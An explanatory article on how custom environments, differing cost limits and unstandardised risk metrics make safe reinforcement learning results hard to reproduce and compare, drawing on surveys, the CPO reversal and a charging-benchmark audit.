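# Custom environments and unstandardised risk metrics in reinforcement learning: why safety results are hard to reproduce and compare

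## What does a safe reinforcement learning result consist of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm or rule-breaking within a stated bound. Researchers study it for robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and, more recently, language models.

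Studies of safe reinforcement learning usually conclude that a training method produced an agent that does its task well and is safe. The meaning of that claim depends on which simulation the researchers used for training, what they counted as harm, how they summarised it, and how much of it they accepted. These choices vary considerably between studies, so two "safe" agents may have little in common.

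### Reward and cost

The environment is the real or simulated system that the agent acts in. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which in general assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

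The same policy earns different returns in different episodes because the starting layout, the environment's behaviour and the policy's own choices all involve chance. Researchers therefore try to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible episodes, but they can measure only the average over the episodes they ran.

For example, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a simulated robot on a flat floor with two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Circular hazard areas are scattered over the floor. The robot can drive through them, and when one lies between the robot and its goal, driving through it is the shortest route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the software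 rearranges the layout before each episode so that the robot cannot succeed by memorising a path.

If only return counts, nothing stops the robot from cutting across the hazards. A designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each step inside a hazard, but Ray and colleagues argue that even a designer who knows how safe the robot should be cannot work out the right penalty before training. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

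*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of its software, makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. One can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car's collision rate is acceptable.

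The environment has to produce a second number, called the cost, that is separate from the reward and records when something unsafe happens. For the robot, the cost is 1 at every step spent in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one can produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly written reward can. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, but conjecture that prohibitions at least carry over between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building.

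### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. As Ray and colleagues score their agents, it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

where π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over episodes, and d is the cost limit. In words: among all policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most d, find the one with the highest expected return. Ray and colleagues set d to 25. Their robot may therefore spend, on average, 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards and still count as safe.

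Because the limit applies to the average, a robot can meet it by spending exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or by staying clear in 39 episodes out of 40 and spending the whole of the fortieth inside a hazard. Some researchers prefer measures based on the worst episodes instead. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the safety constraint, of which a limit on expected total cost is among the most popular.

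That popular version comes in two forms, a plain sum of costs and a discounted one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted form, with a discount factor γ that is usually a little below 1. It multiplies the cost at step t by γ to the power t, so that later costs count for less. If a robot incurs cost at a steady rate of 0.025 per step, its plain total over 1,000 steps is 25, but its discounted total with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5. A limit of 25 on the discounted sum would let the same robot spend roughly 250 steps per episode in hazards. A paper that gives d without saying which sum it applies to leaves the permitted cost uncertain by a factor of about ten in this case.

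Two families of training methods for this problem are common in the literature. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward. During training, they raise the penalty while the measured cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost falls below d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name (CPO), which instead restricts each policy update so that the new policy stays close to the old one and its estimated cost stays within d.

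Neither family keeps an agent strictly within the limit. A Lagrangian penalty reacts to cost the agent has already incurred. Achiam and colleagues prove only that CPO nearly satisfies the limit, with a possible overshoot that grows with the permitted size of the update.

### What a reader needs in order to check a claim

Results sections in this field tend to say that "the method earns return R and satisfies the constraint". For example, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained the hazard-avoiding robot with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty to a standard training algorithm called PPO. The robot earned a return of 6.62 and satisfied the constraint, with a mean cost of 9.06 against a limit of 10.

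To check that sentence, a reader has to know the environment, what incurs a cost, the risk measure (the statistic that turns the costs of many episodes into one number), the cost limit, the uncertainty allowance (any tolerance or margin built into the verdict), and the number of training runs and episodes averaged. The table gives these facts for Spoor and colleagues and for *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), which proposed a new training method and reported strong task performance with high levels of safety. Both teams used the same robot and goal-reaching task from Safety-Gymnasium, a software library that is the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

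| | Spoor and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Goal task, level 1 | Goal task, level 2, with more hazards and with vases |
| What earns a cost | Entering a hazard | Entering a hazard or hitting a vase |
| Risk measure | Mean cost per episode | Mean cost per episode, and share of episodes with no cost at all |
| Cost limit | 10 or 25 | 0 |
| Uncertainty allowance | None: any mean above the limit is a violation | None: one unsafe step makes the episode unsafe |
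| Runs and episodes | 10 seeds, last 5% of 35 million steps | 5 seeds, last 50 training episodes |

(A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices; one seed gives one training run.)

Some of these entries are incomplete on their own. A task's name, for instance, does not fully specify the environment. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports results on five named Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including the level-1 goal task, but it rearranged the cameras and modified the state representation, in both cases following earlier papers. Its agent therefore received different observations from the agent that Spoor and colleagues trained under the same task name.

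The recorded cost may also differ from what an observer would count as unsafe. In the level-1 task, the robot can knock into the only vase without incurring a cost, though someone watching a video of the trained robot might well call that a safety failure. When the robot commits two unsafe acts in the same step, the original Safety Gym software can count them as two or as one, depending on a setting.

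Ray and colleagues deliberately left the cost limit out of the environment for the human designer to set, and they left the form of the constraint to the algorithm. A reader therefore cannot learn either from the benchmark's name.

The uncertainty allowance can change whether a result counts as safe. Spoor and colleagues also trained the robot with a cost limit of 25 and measured a mean cost of 25.52, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across seeds, which they mark as a violation. When Ray and colleagues average over many tasks, they require only that the excess over the limit be zero "or within noise of zero". The same result would plausibly pass by that standard.

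The two teams' amounts of testing differ more than their seed counts. The last 5% of 35 million steps is about 1,750 episodes of 1,000 steps for each seed, while Wagner and colleagues used 50 episodes, either in total or per seed (their wording is ambiguous). Papers also need to label their error bars, because both of these teams report standard deviations, whereas the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals, which shrink as researchers add seeds.

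### Rerunning, rebuilding and comparing

People who ask whether a result is reproducible may have different tests in mind. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers on the subject and sorts them into eight concerns. It uses "reproducibility" only when a different team gets the same results from the original code and data, and "replicability" when that team uses its own code or data.

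*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which independent investigators reach the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) use "policy reproducibility" to mean how little one trained policy's return varies from episode to episode. Because these definitions differ, it is safer to describe the three aims that matter here in plain words.

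Rerunning an experiment means executing the same code and getting the same numbers. It requires the code, the settings and the random seeds, though Raff and colleagues note that different hardware can still produce slightly different arithmetic results. In most of machine learning a team can publish its dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so others need the environment's code rather than a dataset. If a team keeps a custom environment private, publishing the algorithm does little to help others rerun the experiment.

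Rebuilding a result means writing new code from the published description and reaching the same conclusion, for example that one method respects the limit and another does not. The numbers may differ. A failure to reach the same conclusion can be hard to interpret, as the early history of CPO shows. Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO enforced constraints on simulated robots. When Ray and colleagues ran CPO on the Safety Gym tasks, it exceeded the limit on virtually all of them, while Lagrangian methods more or less kept to it. They noted that this contradicted the earlier result.

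They suspected that the new tasks were harder. But they had also left out the original work's learned predictor of failures, so the disagreement has at least two possible causes. Their work did not strictly replicate the 2017 study, and it does not show that the original numbers were wrong.

Comparing means using numbers from different studies to decide which method is better. Raff and colleagues classify this separately, as "model selection". Most readers of a results table want to make this comparison. Unlike rerunning, it requires either that all six facts match across the studies or that the reader has a way to convert between them.

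A study can be easy to rerun and still be useless for comparison. Spoor and colleagues published their code and settings, so anyone with enough computing time can repeat the work. When they raised the cost limit from 10 to 25 and kept the robot, task and algorithm the same, the return rose from 6.62 to 22.83. If two papers had reported these returns without the cost limits, a reader would have concluded that one method was more than three times as good as the other, even though both papers used the same method.

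Whether an agent counts as safe also depends on the standard used. Wagner and colleagues also supply code and instructions for repeating their experiments. On the level-2 goal task, their agent had a mean cost of 18 and finished 68% of its episodes without any violation. That cost is safe under the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used and *CRAX* still uses in 2026, but unsafe under a limit of 10. Wagner and colleagues themselves count any cost as a failure, so by their standard the agent fails in about a third of its episodes. They acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend extra safeguards for any real deployment.

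Applying a common limit to published costs afterwards does not make the results comparable, because the limit also shapes the training. A Lagrangian method keeps adjusting its penalty until the cost settles near the limit d that the researchers chose, so training with a limit of 10 produces a different policy from training with a limit of 25. At a limit of zero, measured cost can never fall below the limit, so the penalty can rise but never come down. Wagner and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the penalty's starting value. They ran PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline with a limit of zero, so readers can infer little from its scores about how it would perform at a limit of 25.

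## How common are custom environments and incomplete descriptions?

No published survey appears to have checked a large sample of safe reinforcement learning papers for all six facts that a comparison needs. Several reviews have measured parts of the problem, usually while studying another question. Their numbers are useful but depend heavily on how the reviewers chose their papers.

### What 72 safe reinforcement learning papers tested

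Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to answering this question. To find out what researchers in the field mean by risk, they searched six digital libraries for English-language papers published between January 2017 and August 2022. The search returned 418 unique papers. They kept the 72 that had passed peer review, appeared in an AI-related venue, proposed or extended a method, tested it in at least one experiment, and treated risk as part of the problem or the solution.

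Those 72 papers contain 168 experiments. Of these, 42 experiments in 26 papers use grid worlds, in which the agent moves between squares on a small board and must reach a goal while avoiding hazards such as holes. A grid world is quick to write, and most teams wrote their own. The only common layouts were "cliff world", for which the reviewers cite five papers, and "frozen lake", for which they cite three. By these counts, roughly 18 of the 26 papers used a grid that no other paper in the sample used.

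This is the nearest thing to a count of custom environments in safe reinforcement learning, and it covers only a quarter of the experiments. The largest group is robot control, with 62 experiments in 22 papers. For nine of those papers, the reviewers name OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks, or MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Other papers involved flying a helicopter or keeping a small humanoid robot upright. The reviewers did not count how many of the 62 experiments used a public task unchanged. A paper that names a public task may still have changed it, as *SafeDreamer* did by altering the cameras.

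The reviewers also sorted the experiments into toy problems, engineering, economics, medicine and computer science, and 58 of the 72 papers had experiments in only one of these domains.

Disagreement about what counts as risk may matter more for comparing results. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues listed 178 "risk factors", meaning undesirable features of an environment that the agent should avoid or mitigate, and grouped them into 13 types. The most common were hazard states (36), which harm the agent but let it continue, and death states (32), which end the task. "Constraints" and "costs", the types closest to the constrained Markov decision process, together account for 36. Some other types have little to do with harm. Ten factors involve randomness in the reward, and six involve a random starting position, which Ray and colleagues treat as a routine feature of their hazard-avoiding robot's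 task. The reviewers concluded that the literature appears to have no general definition of risk, and proposed one.

For 67 of the 178 factors, no real-world severity could be assigned because the environment was purely theoretical. Such an environment can still show whether an algorithm does what its designers intended, but it offers no basis for choosing a cost limit. If falling into a hole corresponds to nothing outside the program, there is no way to judge whether one fall in 20 episodes is acceptable.

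For 35 factors, some of which may be among the 67, the reviewers could not work out how often the bad event happens, because some papers lacked the necessary details and some environments were too complex. They do not say how many factors fall under each reason, so poor description was to blame for at most 35. They also put no factor in their rarest category, for events with less than a 1% chance of following from an action that can cause them, so the accidents in these test environments are fairly frequent.

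The reviewers acknowledge that deciding what counts as a risk factor is partly subjective, and their methods section describes no check by a second reader. The search stopped in August 2022, so the figures cannot show whether practice has improved since.

### How often papers leave out part of the problem

The best count of incomplete descriptions comes from a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to tasks such as defending a computer network. The field is relevant because it has few standard environments, so teams usually have to build their own and readers depend on the written description. The 66 papers are not about safe reinforcement learning in the sense used so far,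 and the reviewers did not look for cost limits.

The reviewers cut 1,603 papers to 363 by requiring either a highly ranked venue or more than 10 citations a year with a reputable publisher, and then to 66 by topic, language and length. For each paper, they checked whether the problem definition made four components clear: the state space (the information that describes the situation), the actions available, the transitions (how the environment responds to an action), and the reward. Only 27 of the 66 papers (40.9%) defined all four clearly.

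The table gives that result along with three related counts, each out of 66 papers.

| | Complete | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | 27 | 35 | 4 |
| Training settings and network design | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Repeated training runs with an analysis of their spread | 22 | 6 | 38 |
| Evidence that training had settled before it stopped | 19 | 19 | 28 |

The state space was unclear most often, in 22 papers, followed by the transitions in 18, the actions in 14 and the reward in 10. Anyone rebuilding one of these environments has to guess at the unclear parts. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a paper that describes its reward as a bonus for detecting attacks and a penalty for false alarms. The description omits the size of each, so two people could follow it and train agents that behave very differently.

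Two reviewers judged each paper independently. Across all 11 kinds of problem, they agreed 81.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.712. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement; 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.) They agreed less often about the problem definition, initially disagreeing on 16 of the 66 papers (75.8% agreement, kappa 0.579). They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so the count of 27 complete definitions is probably generous.

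The sample also favours prominent papers, which the reviewers take to mean that even strong work has these problems. Less prominent papers probably don't describe their environments any better, but the review did not test that, and its percentages can't be assumed to apply to safe reinforcement learning.

### A shared simulator is not a shared environment

In research on power grids, agents do not all face the same task, even when they share a simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares 26 methods for relieving overloaded lines by changing how the grid is connected, and most of them use the public simulator Grid2Op. Its 36-substation grid allows about 66,800 ways of reconfiguring a substation. One team let its agent choose among 66,674 of them, and another gave its agent a list of 208.

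The reviewers had trouble establishing some of these choices. When a team had not documented what its agent could observe, the reviewers checked the team's public code, and they left the method out of that comparison if the code was also unclear. Many of the agents act only when the load on a line passes a threshold. One method's threshold was undocumented, so the reviewers inferred a value of 0.95 from a number in the reward function. They also noticed that papers report different numbers of possible actions for the same grid, perhaps because the teams ran different versions of Grid2Op.

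*RL2Grid* (2025), which introduced a benchmark designed with grid operators, describes a lack of standardised benchmarks as an obstacle to progress in this field. This is an argument for a new benchmark, not a count of how many studies use custom environments.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews 44 studies in which several agents control the traffic lights at different junctions. CityFlow was the second most popular simulator, with 10 studies, followed by VISSIM with 5 and Aimsun with 2. VISSIM and Aimsun are commercial products, so rerunning the studies that used them may require a paid licence, even if the researchers published everything they wrote.

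The simulator's name also leaves most of the environment unspecified. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) describe a benchmark for assigning electric cars to charging stations. It runs on SUMO, a widely used free traffic simulator, but they supplied the road maps of Rabat and Tangier, the demand at different times of day, a model of how charging stations fail, and the reward. A survey that counts simulators would record "SUMO" but none of these additions.

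### Simulation-only results and unreleased code

When researchers test a method only in simulation, readers cannot check the researchers' assumptions against a physical system. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (November 2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, repeats an older finding by Wang and Hong that only 11% of the reinforcement learning studies they examined had applied their method in a real building. The review still relies on this figure, which suggests that nobody has produced a better one.

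*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) covers 220 studies of surgical robots that learn by reinforcement, by imitation or with large pretrained models. The reviewers estimate that 65–70% of the studies were simulation only and that fewer than 20% reported statistics over several seeds. Most released no training code. These are partly the reviewers' impressions, not strict counts, and they are not always consistent. For example, the abstract gives a figure of under 3% of applied studies for explicit safety-constrained methods, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulation, but one table gives roughly 5–10% for safe and constrained reinforcement learning.

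A firmer result is that the reviewers could not pool their studies statistically. They had planned a systematic review and had 220 studies, but the robots, tasks and outcome measures differed too much. Only seven of the studies they found paired simulated with real performance. When studies differ this much, even a large literature may give no overall estimate of how well, or how safely, the methods work.

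*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the one proper count of released code. Of the 182 papers in a series of invited sessions at a major control conference between 2016 and 2025, 38 (20.9%) had released code. The sessions covered many ways of combining machine learning with control, not just reinforcement learning, and papers in invited sessions are not a random sample. The figure also does not distinguish between code for the algorithm and code for the environment. As a rough guide, though, it suggests that most experiments in this area cannot be rerun from public materials.

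Moumni and colleagues checked ten works from their own reference list and found that five reported seeds or some measure of uncertainty. Ten works chosen this way, several of them about research methods in general, are not enough to estimate how common such reporting is in any field. Moumni and colleagues also cite a survey in which Gundersen and Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two general AI conferences and found none that documented every variable needed to reproduce its results. That survey is older and not specific to reinforcement learning, but it suggests that incomplete description is not limited to safety research.

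A complete description can also be wrong. When Moumni and colleagues audited their own charging benchmark, they found that the size of the agent's state given in the project's papers did not match what the code fed to the neural network. A reviewer who read only the papers would have had no reason to mark the description as incomplete, so counts like those of McFadden and colleagues may miss some of the environments that outsiders would fail to rebuild.

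### What nobody has counted

No published survey appears to report how many current safe reinforcement learning papers state their cost limit, or how many of those justify it. There also appear to be no published counts of how many papers specify whether the limit applies to a discounted or undiscounted sum of costs, or how many alter a standard environment without renaming it.

This is partly because surveys of safe reinforcement learning mostly cover methods. For example, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) covers techniques that use a mathematical function to certify that a system remains stable or stays inside a safe region. It sorts papers by the type of function and its role in the algorithm. These categories suit a reader choosing a technique, but they don't record the environment or the limit.

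Surveys of environments have the opposite weakness, because they tend to start from environments that are already well known. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) maps reinforcement learning environments from 2013 to 2025 using an automated search that keeps only papers that meet a citation threshold. The threshold was 50 citations for papers from 2017 to 2020, 30 for papers from 2021 to 2023, and 8 for papers from 2024 and 2025. These thresholds are reasonable for identifying milestones, which was the survey's aim, but they will usually exclude an environment that one team built for one study and nobody reused.

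Existing methods are enough to survey how papers report cost limits. Two reviewers could take a random sample of recent papers, record the six facts for each, much as McFadden and colleagues did for problem definitions, and check the code where it is public. Without such a survey, the claim that most safe reinforcement learning papers do not justify their limits is plausible but unquantified.

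## How does the choice of environment change the result?

Changing the environment can change the safety score even when the algorithm, the cost limit and the risk measure stay the same. Some of these changes are deliberate, such as making the task harder. Others are side effects of settings that papers rarely discuss, and a few are programming errors that went unnoticed for months.

### Settings that move the score

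In simulated robotics, a physics engine calculates what happens when a robot's foot hits the floor or its body bumps into a box. Engines calculate these contacts differently, so the same action can leave the robot in a slightly different place. Near a hazard, that may change a cost of 0 to a cost of 1, and the agent then trains on different data. Changing software versions can have the same effect, and versions are easy to lose track of. Moumni and colleagues report the simulator version for their charging benchmark, but they did not record the versions of some supporting libraries and can no longer recover them.

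Layout randomisation affects what a low cost shows about a robot. A robot that faces a new layout in every episode, as in Safety Gym, has to detect the hazards and steer around them, which is harder to learn than a fixed path. Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing, though their software allows it, so their scores measure performance on new layouts of the same kind as those used in training.

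The agent's observations also change the result, because an agent can avoid only what it can detect. *CRAX* trained four methods on the same tasks using sensor readings, images from a camera on the robot, or images from a camera watching the robot from outside. Every method earned the most reward with sensor readings, less with the robot's own camera, and the least with the outside camera. The cost limit was also harder to meet with images, particularly those from the outside camera. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images.

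Much smaller changes to the observations may also have an effect. McFadden and colleagues retrained an agent that tests websites for a common security flaw by building trial inputs. The original environment used one feature for several HTML tags, so the agent could not always tell what it had built. When they split up these merged features, the observation grew from 47 numbers to 53, and the share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs overlap (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

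Action scaling matters most for methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, because "nearest" depends on the units. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by changing its braking by 5 units or its steering by 10. The method will brake, but if a programmer rescales the steering so that the same swerve counts as 1 unit, the method will swerve instead. Safety Gym scales every action to between −1 and 1, partly by hand-tuning, and Ray and colleagues caution that these choices may not be the best.

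Episode length changes how strict a cost limit is. *CRAX* applies the same limit of 25 to 200-step episodes in which a robot arm reaches for a target and to 2,000-step episodes in which a robot pushes a block. This allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the reaching task and 0.0125 in the pushing task, so the arm can incur cost ten times as fast and still count as safe.

Finally, some environments end the episode when a violation occurs. This stops the cost from rising further. It also takes away the reward the agent could still have earned, which gives the agent a reason to avoid violations even if its algorithm ignores costs. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, some of which stop the episode when the cost exceeds the limit. The paper explains that some of these algorithms have a reported cost of exactly 25.00 because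 of this stopping rule. That figure does not show how high the cost would have gone without the rule.

Episodes can also end for reasons unrelated to the cost. In *CRAX*, falling over ends the episode for most of the walking robots, and a robot that falls after 50 steps cannot break a speed limit in the remaining 1,950. The FOCOPS method met the cost limit on the humanoid speed task with a mean cost of 3.1, but it earned less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward (228 against 2,443). Either early falls or a robot that barely moves would produce this pattern.

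### Why did CPO pass in 2017 and fail in 2019?

CPO's reversal is the best known in the field: it kept to its constraints in the 2017 tests by Achiam and colleagues and exceeded the limit in Safety Gym two years later. Ray and colleagues measured the size of the failure across all 18 tasks with a normalised violation:

$$\bar{M} = \frac{\max(0,\ J - d)}{J_{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

Here J is the agent's mean cost per episode, d is the cost limit of 25, and J_PPO is the mean cost per episode of an agent trained with PPO and no cost limit. A score of 0 means that the agent stayed within the limit, and a score of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as the PPO agent did.

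CPO's average score was 0.593, compared with 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the same kind of penalty to an older algorithm called TRPO. On a task where the unconstrained agent has a mean cost of 125, a score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 84, more than three times the limit.

This average combines very different results. CPO scored 0.353 with the simple point robot, 0.361 with a wheeled car and 1.065 with a four-legged robot, so with the four-legged robot it exceeded the limit by slightly more than an agent that had no limit. The two Lagrangian methods kept that robot's cost down, but their returns were 0% and 5% of unconstrained PPO's, so they had hardly learned the task.

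Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's estimates, and two later studies help to test their suspicion that the new tasks were harder.

In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) reused a set of tasks from the 2017 paper, keeping the original geometry, reward and cost. In these tasks, a robot earns reward for running around a circle but must stay inside a smaller safe region. CPO and both Lagrangian methods roughly respected the limit, so the 2017 result does not look like a fluke.

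Zhang and colleagues also trained two simulated robots under a speed limit, with ten seeds each. CPO's mean cost was just under the limit for both (100.25 against a limit of 103.12, and 150.05 against 151.99). TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the smallest violations in Safety Gym, had the largest here, exceeding both limits with costs of 107.82 and 164.93.

The OmniSafe results are more informative because Ji and colleagues ran the same library on both kinds of task with a cost limit of 25. CPO's mean cost stayed within the limit, ranging from 0.18 to 21.90, on speed-limit tasks with robots modelled on an ant, a hopper, a humanoid, a swimmer and a walker. It exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, which are derived from Safety Gym. The table gives the mean costs for those eight.

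| Robot and task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, level 1 | 28.84 | 22.98 | 25.80 | 55.72 |
| Point, goal, level 2 | 40.84 | 26.00 | 41.20 | 159.28 |
| Point, button, level 1 | 40.00 | 31.16 | 20.80 | 152.48 |
| Point, button, level 2 | 48.92 | 25.10 | 33.72 | 166.60 |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 43.32 | 26.80 | 21.72 | 58.06 |
| Car, goal, level 2 | 32.66 | 39.98 | 13.82 | 194.16 |
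| Car, button, level 1 | 37.86 | 37.54 | 55.50 | 373.98 |
| Car, button, level 2 | 48.56 | 20.36 | 47.86 | 312.64 |

CPO still does worst overall, but the gap is much smaller than in 2019. The Lagrangian methods also exceed the limit on most of these tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on six and PPO-Lagrangian on five. Applying Ray and colleagues' formula to the mean costs gives an average of about 0.16 for CPO, 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In 2019, CPO scored about 0.36 with the same two robots. This comparison is rough because the 2019 averages include box-pushing tasks and apply the formula to each training run separately.

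The type of task therefore seems to explain why CPO passes in some studies and fails in others, possibly because a speed limit depends on the robot's own speed, which it can sense and control at every step, while the cost of a hazard depends on a layout that changes every episode. CPO relies on an estimate of the cost after each update, and that estimate is probably less accurate for hazards.

CPO's violations were more than twice as large in 2019 as in 2023 on similar tasks, so task type does not explain the difference. Implementation and tuning are the obvious candidates. Ray and colleagues omitted the failure predictor, used only three seeds, and warned against treating their hand-tuned results as the best that each type of algorithm could do.

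In *CRAX*, lowering one general setting of PPO-Lagrangian, which limits how far each update can move the policy, raised its reward on the block-pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2 but its cost only from 24.6 to 24.9. If CPO behaves similarly, tuning alone would not account for a large change in cost, but *CRAX* did not test CPO. Putting the failure predictor back into CPO and rerunning the Safety Gym tasks would be a more direct test.

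### Rebuilding the same task on another physics engine

The CPO studies changed the task and the code together. *CRAX* makes a narrower comparison in an appendix. It rebuilds several Safety-Gymnasium tasks on MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator that runs on graphics processors, and compares training on the new version with training on the original to see how closely they match.

The comparison used a task in which a four-legged "ant" runs forwards under a speed limit, because a standard robot model and one speed threshold define it almost completely. Both versions of the task used the same threshold (2.62 metres per second), the PPO-Lagrangian algorithm, a cost limit of 25, 1,000-step episodes, 2 million training steps and ten seeds.

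In both versions, the return settled near 3,000 and the cost oscillated around 25, but training progressed differently. The return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in *CRAX* and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost overshot the limit by less in *CRAX*. A team that stopped at 1 million steps would have had a fully trained agent in *CRAX* but only a half-trained one in Safety-Gymnasium. A team that counted violations during training would also have reported different totals for the two versions.

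The starting returns also differed, at about −10 in *CRAX* and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium, because the two programs handle large actions differently. *CRAX* squashes every action into the permitted range before calculating the penalty for effort. The Safety-Gymnasium set-up calculates the penalty before the simulator trims the action, so an untrained agent is penalised for movements that the robot never makes. The gap closed as training went on.

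This comparison does not isolate the effect of the physics engine. The two versions resolve contacts differently, but they also use different implementations of PPO-Lagrangian, with different network sizes and optimiser settings. *CRAX* describes it as a sanity check and does not claim that the versions are equivalent step by step. The comparison covers only one task, chosen because it was the easiest to match.

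*CRAX* deliberately makes its navigation tasks harder than Safety-Gymnasium's and states that scores on them are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers. Readers may still compare them because the task names are similar. On the level-1 goal task in *CRAX*, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 34.3 with a mean cost of 24.9. Spoor and colleagues measured a return of 22.83 and a cost of 25.52 on Safety-Gymnasium's level-1 goal task, with the same algorithm and the same cost limit of 25.

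The return in *CRAX* is 50% higher, but the difference is not evidence about the quality of either agent, because the hazards are different and *CRAX* trained for about 14 times as many steps. The "point" robot in *CRAX* is also a sphere that can move in any direction, whereas the one in Safety Gym has to turn before it can drive somewhere new.

### Five silent defects in a charging benchmark

In all of these cases, the environment worked as its designers intended. But when Moumni and colleagues audited their own benchmark for assigning electric cars to charging stations, they found five defects that had altered the environment, the reward or the observations. The simulations had still finished normally, and the results looked plausible. The benchmark compares five agents: one that chooses at random, one that follows a hand-written rule, and three that learn. Of the three learning agents,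 DQN and Double DQN use neural networks, and the other stores its estimates in a table.

The most technical defect was that this benchmark used a single random number generator for both the station failures and the agents' own random choices. Researchers often run two agents with the same seed so that both face the same traffic and equipment failures, and any difference in their scores should then come from the agents. But DQN drew up to 64 numbers per learning step, while the random agent drew one. After the first learning step, the two agents were at different points in the sequence, so different stations failed at different times even though the seeds matched.

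Moumni and colleagues saw the consequences in an older experiment, which compared two versions of DQN's reward in 42 seed-matched pairs of runs. A separate generator controlled the number of cars, so it was the same within every pair. The pattern of station failures differed in all 42 pairs, and the total number of failures differed in 34.

A second defect affected a before-and-after comparison of a change to the reward. Only the new version was supposed to limit the reward to between −2 and +1, but the code applied the limit to the old version too, so the "before" condition already contained part of the change. The audit did not measure how much this altered the results.

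The third defect almost eliminated the penalty for long detours, which was meant to have a weight of 1.0 in the reward. The code scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 for the neural network, but the reward function then divided it by 10,000, as though it were still in metres. So the penalty at the end of a charging trip could never exceed one ten-thousandth of its intended maximum, while the other parts of the reward had weights between 1.5 and 5. The table-based agent received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the benchmark was comparing agents with different rewards.

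The fourth defect is the most relevant to safety measurement because it inflated a count of bad events. When a car could not get a place at a charging station, the software was supposed to record one rejection. Instead, it checked the car again every simulated second and recorded another rejection each time. For DQN in the Rabat evening rush hour, this produced an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 cars had set out. That is at least 125 times the correct number, since some of the 75 may never have asked for a charger. Each false rejection also went into the agent's training data as a separate bad outcome.

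Dividing the published counts by 125 would not correct them, because the inflation varied by city and agent. Averaged over runs, the counts were inflated 94 to 103 times in Rabat for the four agents other than the random one, and 9 to 13 times in Tangier. A comparison of the two cities based on these counts would have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

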